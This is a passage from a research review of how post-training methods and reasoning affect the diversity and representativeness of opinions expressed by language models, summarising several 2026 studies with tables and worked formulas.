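The next table compares the trained Qwen3-8B with models that were explicitly asked for several perspectives. The middle column shows the average probability, as estimated by another model, that a reply expresses a reference perspective. The last column shows an adjusted score on OvertonBench, which measures whether groups feel represented.

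| Model | Match with references | Adjusted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The small trained model beat GPT-5.4 on questions from the dataset it had trained on, but not on the outside benchmark. Part of its lead may come from learning the form of the reference perspectives. These derive from the Value Kaleidoscope data, which consist of values, rights and duties, while the other models were prompted for historical, technical, economic and similar viewpoints. Many of the references were also machine-written and then reviewed by people, so covering them isn't the same as covering views that people expressed on their own.

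Fu and colleagues also changed the OvertonBench judging prompt. Under the original prompt, the judge rates how well the whole reply represents one person's view, which can favour a reply that takes that person's side. Under the new one, the judge rates whether the reply contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view. Someone who supports a carbon tax only with rebates might not feel represented by a page-long reply with one paragraph on rebates, but that reply could now score well. The researchers accept that the new prompt measures whether a view is included, not whether the person feels represented, and they treat it as an adjusted setting. Their scores can be compared with each other but not with scores from the original prompt.

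The gain over the prompted Qwen3-8B shows that reinforcement learning can widen the range of views in a reply when a wider range is rewarded. The comparison doesn't show whether reasoning contributed to the gain, because no model was trained with the same reward to write the summary without listing perspectives first.

### Losing other perspectives without any reasoning

Post-training can narrow a model's views even when the model never reasons. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models toward one side of six cultural differences, such as individualism versus collectivism. They used fine-tuning and two kinds of preference training, RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In the multiple-choice tests, they read each model's answer from its first token,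 so the model could not reason before answering.

The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they became worse at taking the other side when prompted. Most failures occurred because the models could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested value. In a small share, they identified it but ignored the instruction. Further training on identification alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the models' default views. A developer may therefore be able to keep a firm default without losing steerability.

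RLHF maximises reward but limits how far the model can move from its starting point. The best possible model under this objective has the form

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker limit. Suppose that a model starts evenly split between two answers and one has a reward 0.1 higher, perhaps because slightly more raters liked it. At $\beta = 10$, the model gives that answer 73% of the time. At $\beta = 50$, it gives it more than 99% of the time. A small majority among raters can therefore become near-unanimity in the model.

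Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer chooses how often each perspective should appear and the model maximises reward within that limit. In their test, this improved the reward on one cultural difference and brought the spread of views on another closer to its target.

*Spectrum Tuning* instead changes what the model learns to predict. Sorensen and colleagues designed it to avoid the loss of adaptability that they had found after instruction tuning. They fine-tune a base model on many sequences of answers from the same person or source, for one pass through the data. The model learns to give each answer directly, and training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the real answer. If 60% of a city says yes and the model gives yes a probability of $q$, training therefore maximises

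$$0.6\log q + 0.4\log(1-q)$$

which is highest at $q = 0.6$. A reward for matching a random resident pushes the same model to $q = 1$. On 15 comparisons with new multiple-choice tasks, this training gave better probabilities than the base model in 14, but it improved accuracy in only three and lowered it in two. The method mainly improves how the model spreads its probability, so a benchmark that scored only top answers would miss most of the benefit.

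Neither study tests reasoning. But together with Hu and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning helps mainly where people agree, they show that a reasoning model could represent people's opinions poorly because of training it shares with direct-answer models.

### The same opinions with and without reasoning

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained all four versions of the complete test.

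| Study | Fine-tuning, direct answers | Fine-tuning, with reasoning | Reinforcement learning, direct answers | Reinforcement learning, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fu and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, as a list of views |
| Dierking and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
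| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers chose American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They mixed the two groups' answers in eleven proportions and trained three base models on each mixture. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic and a model gave the Democratic answer to 85% of the questions, it had amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points.

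The table shows this measure for models that answer directly, averaged over three models and three pairs of groups. The questions are reworded versions of those in training. Always siding with the larger group would score 25 points.

| Training | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 15.4 points |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 16.5 points |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 8.9 points |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 points |
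| Fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 points |

GRPO amplified the imbalance less than fine-tuning did, although its reward favours always choosing the larger group's answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's training signal weakens as the eight sampled replies become more alike. The model may then stop changing before it reaches the strategy with the highest reward. If so, longer training or more varied samples could increase the amplification.

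For the reasoning versions, GPT-5.4 wrote a short chain of thought supporting each group's answer, and the models learned to write one before answering. During GRPO, the models wrote their own. Amplification largely disappeared, and the models gave a group's answer about as often as it appeared in the training data. Reasoning also weakened the learned preference on subjects absent from training.

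This is the best evidence that reasoning itself need not make a model one-sided, because both settings used the same questions, answers and mixtures. One possible reason is that the training data contain arguments for both sides. A model that learns to write a Democratic argument 70% of the time and a Republican one 30% of the time will give answers in about the same proportion.

The difference may also come partly from how the answers were read. For direct answers, Liu and colleagues took the most probable option, which turns a slight preference into a definite choice. If the reasoning models sampled their chains of reasoning at random, their answers would vary more for that reason alone. But direct answers still amplified the imbalance when the researchers used the full probabilities, so the reading method can't explain the whole difference.

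The measure also covers only part of representativeness. A model could side with Democrats on 70% of questions while always giving the same answer to each one. It would match the mixture across the survey without reflecting how opinion divides on any single issue. Asking each question many times, with and without reasoning, would show whether the benefit extends to individual questions.

Liu and colleagues trained teacher models to favour opposite groups, then had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary benchmarks, including one on school mathematics. Smaller models trained on these answers picked up some of their teacher's political, educational or religious leaning, although the data contained no opinion questions. This result is relevant to the many comparisons that use distilled reasoning models.

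Samway et al. and Ni et al. both tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so some of the differences they found may come from R1's own leanings rather than from reasoning. Liu et al. chose teachers that leaned in opposite directions, so ordinary distillation may transfer less of a teacher's leaning. To separate the effect of R1's leanings from the effect of reasoning, researchers could train one student on R1's answers with their reasoning traces and another on the same answers without them.
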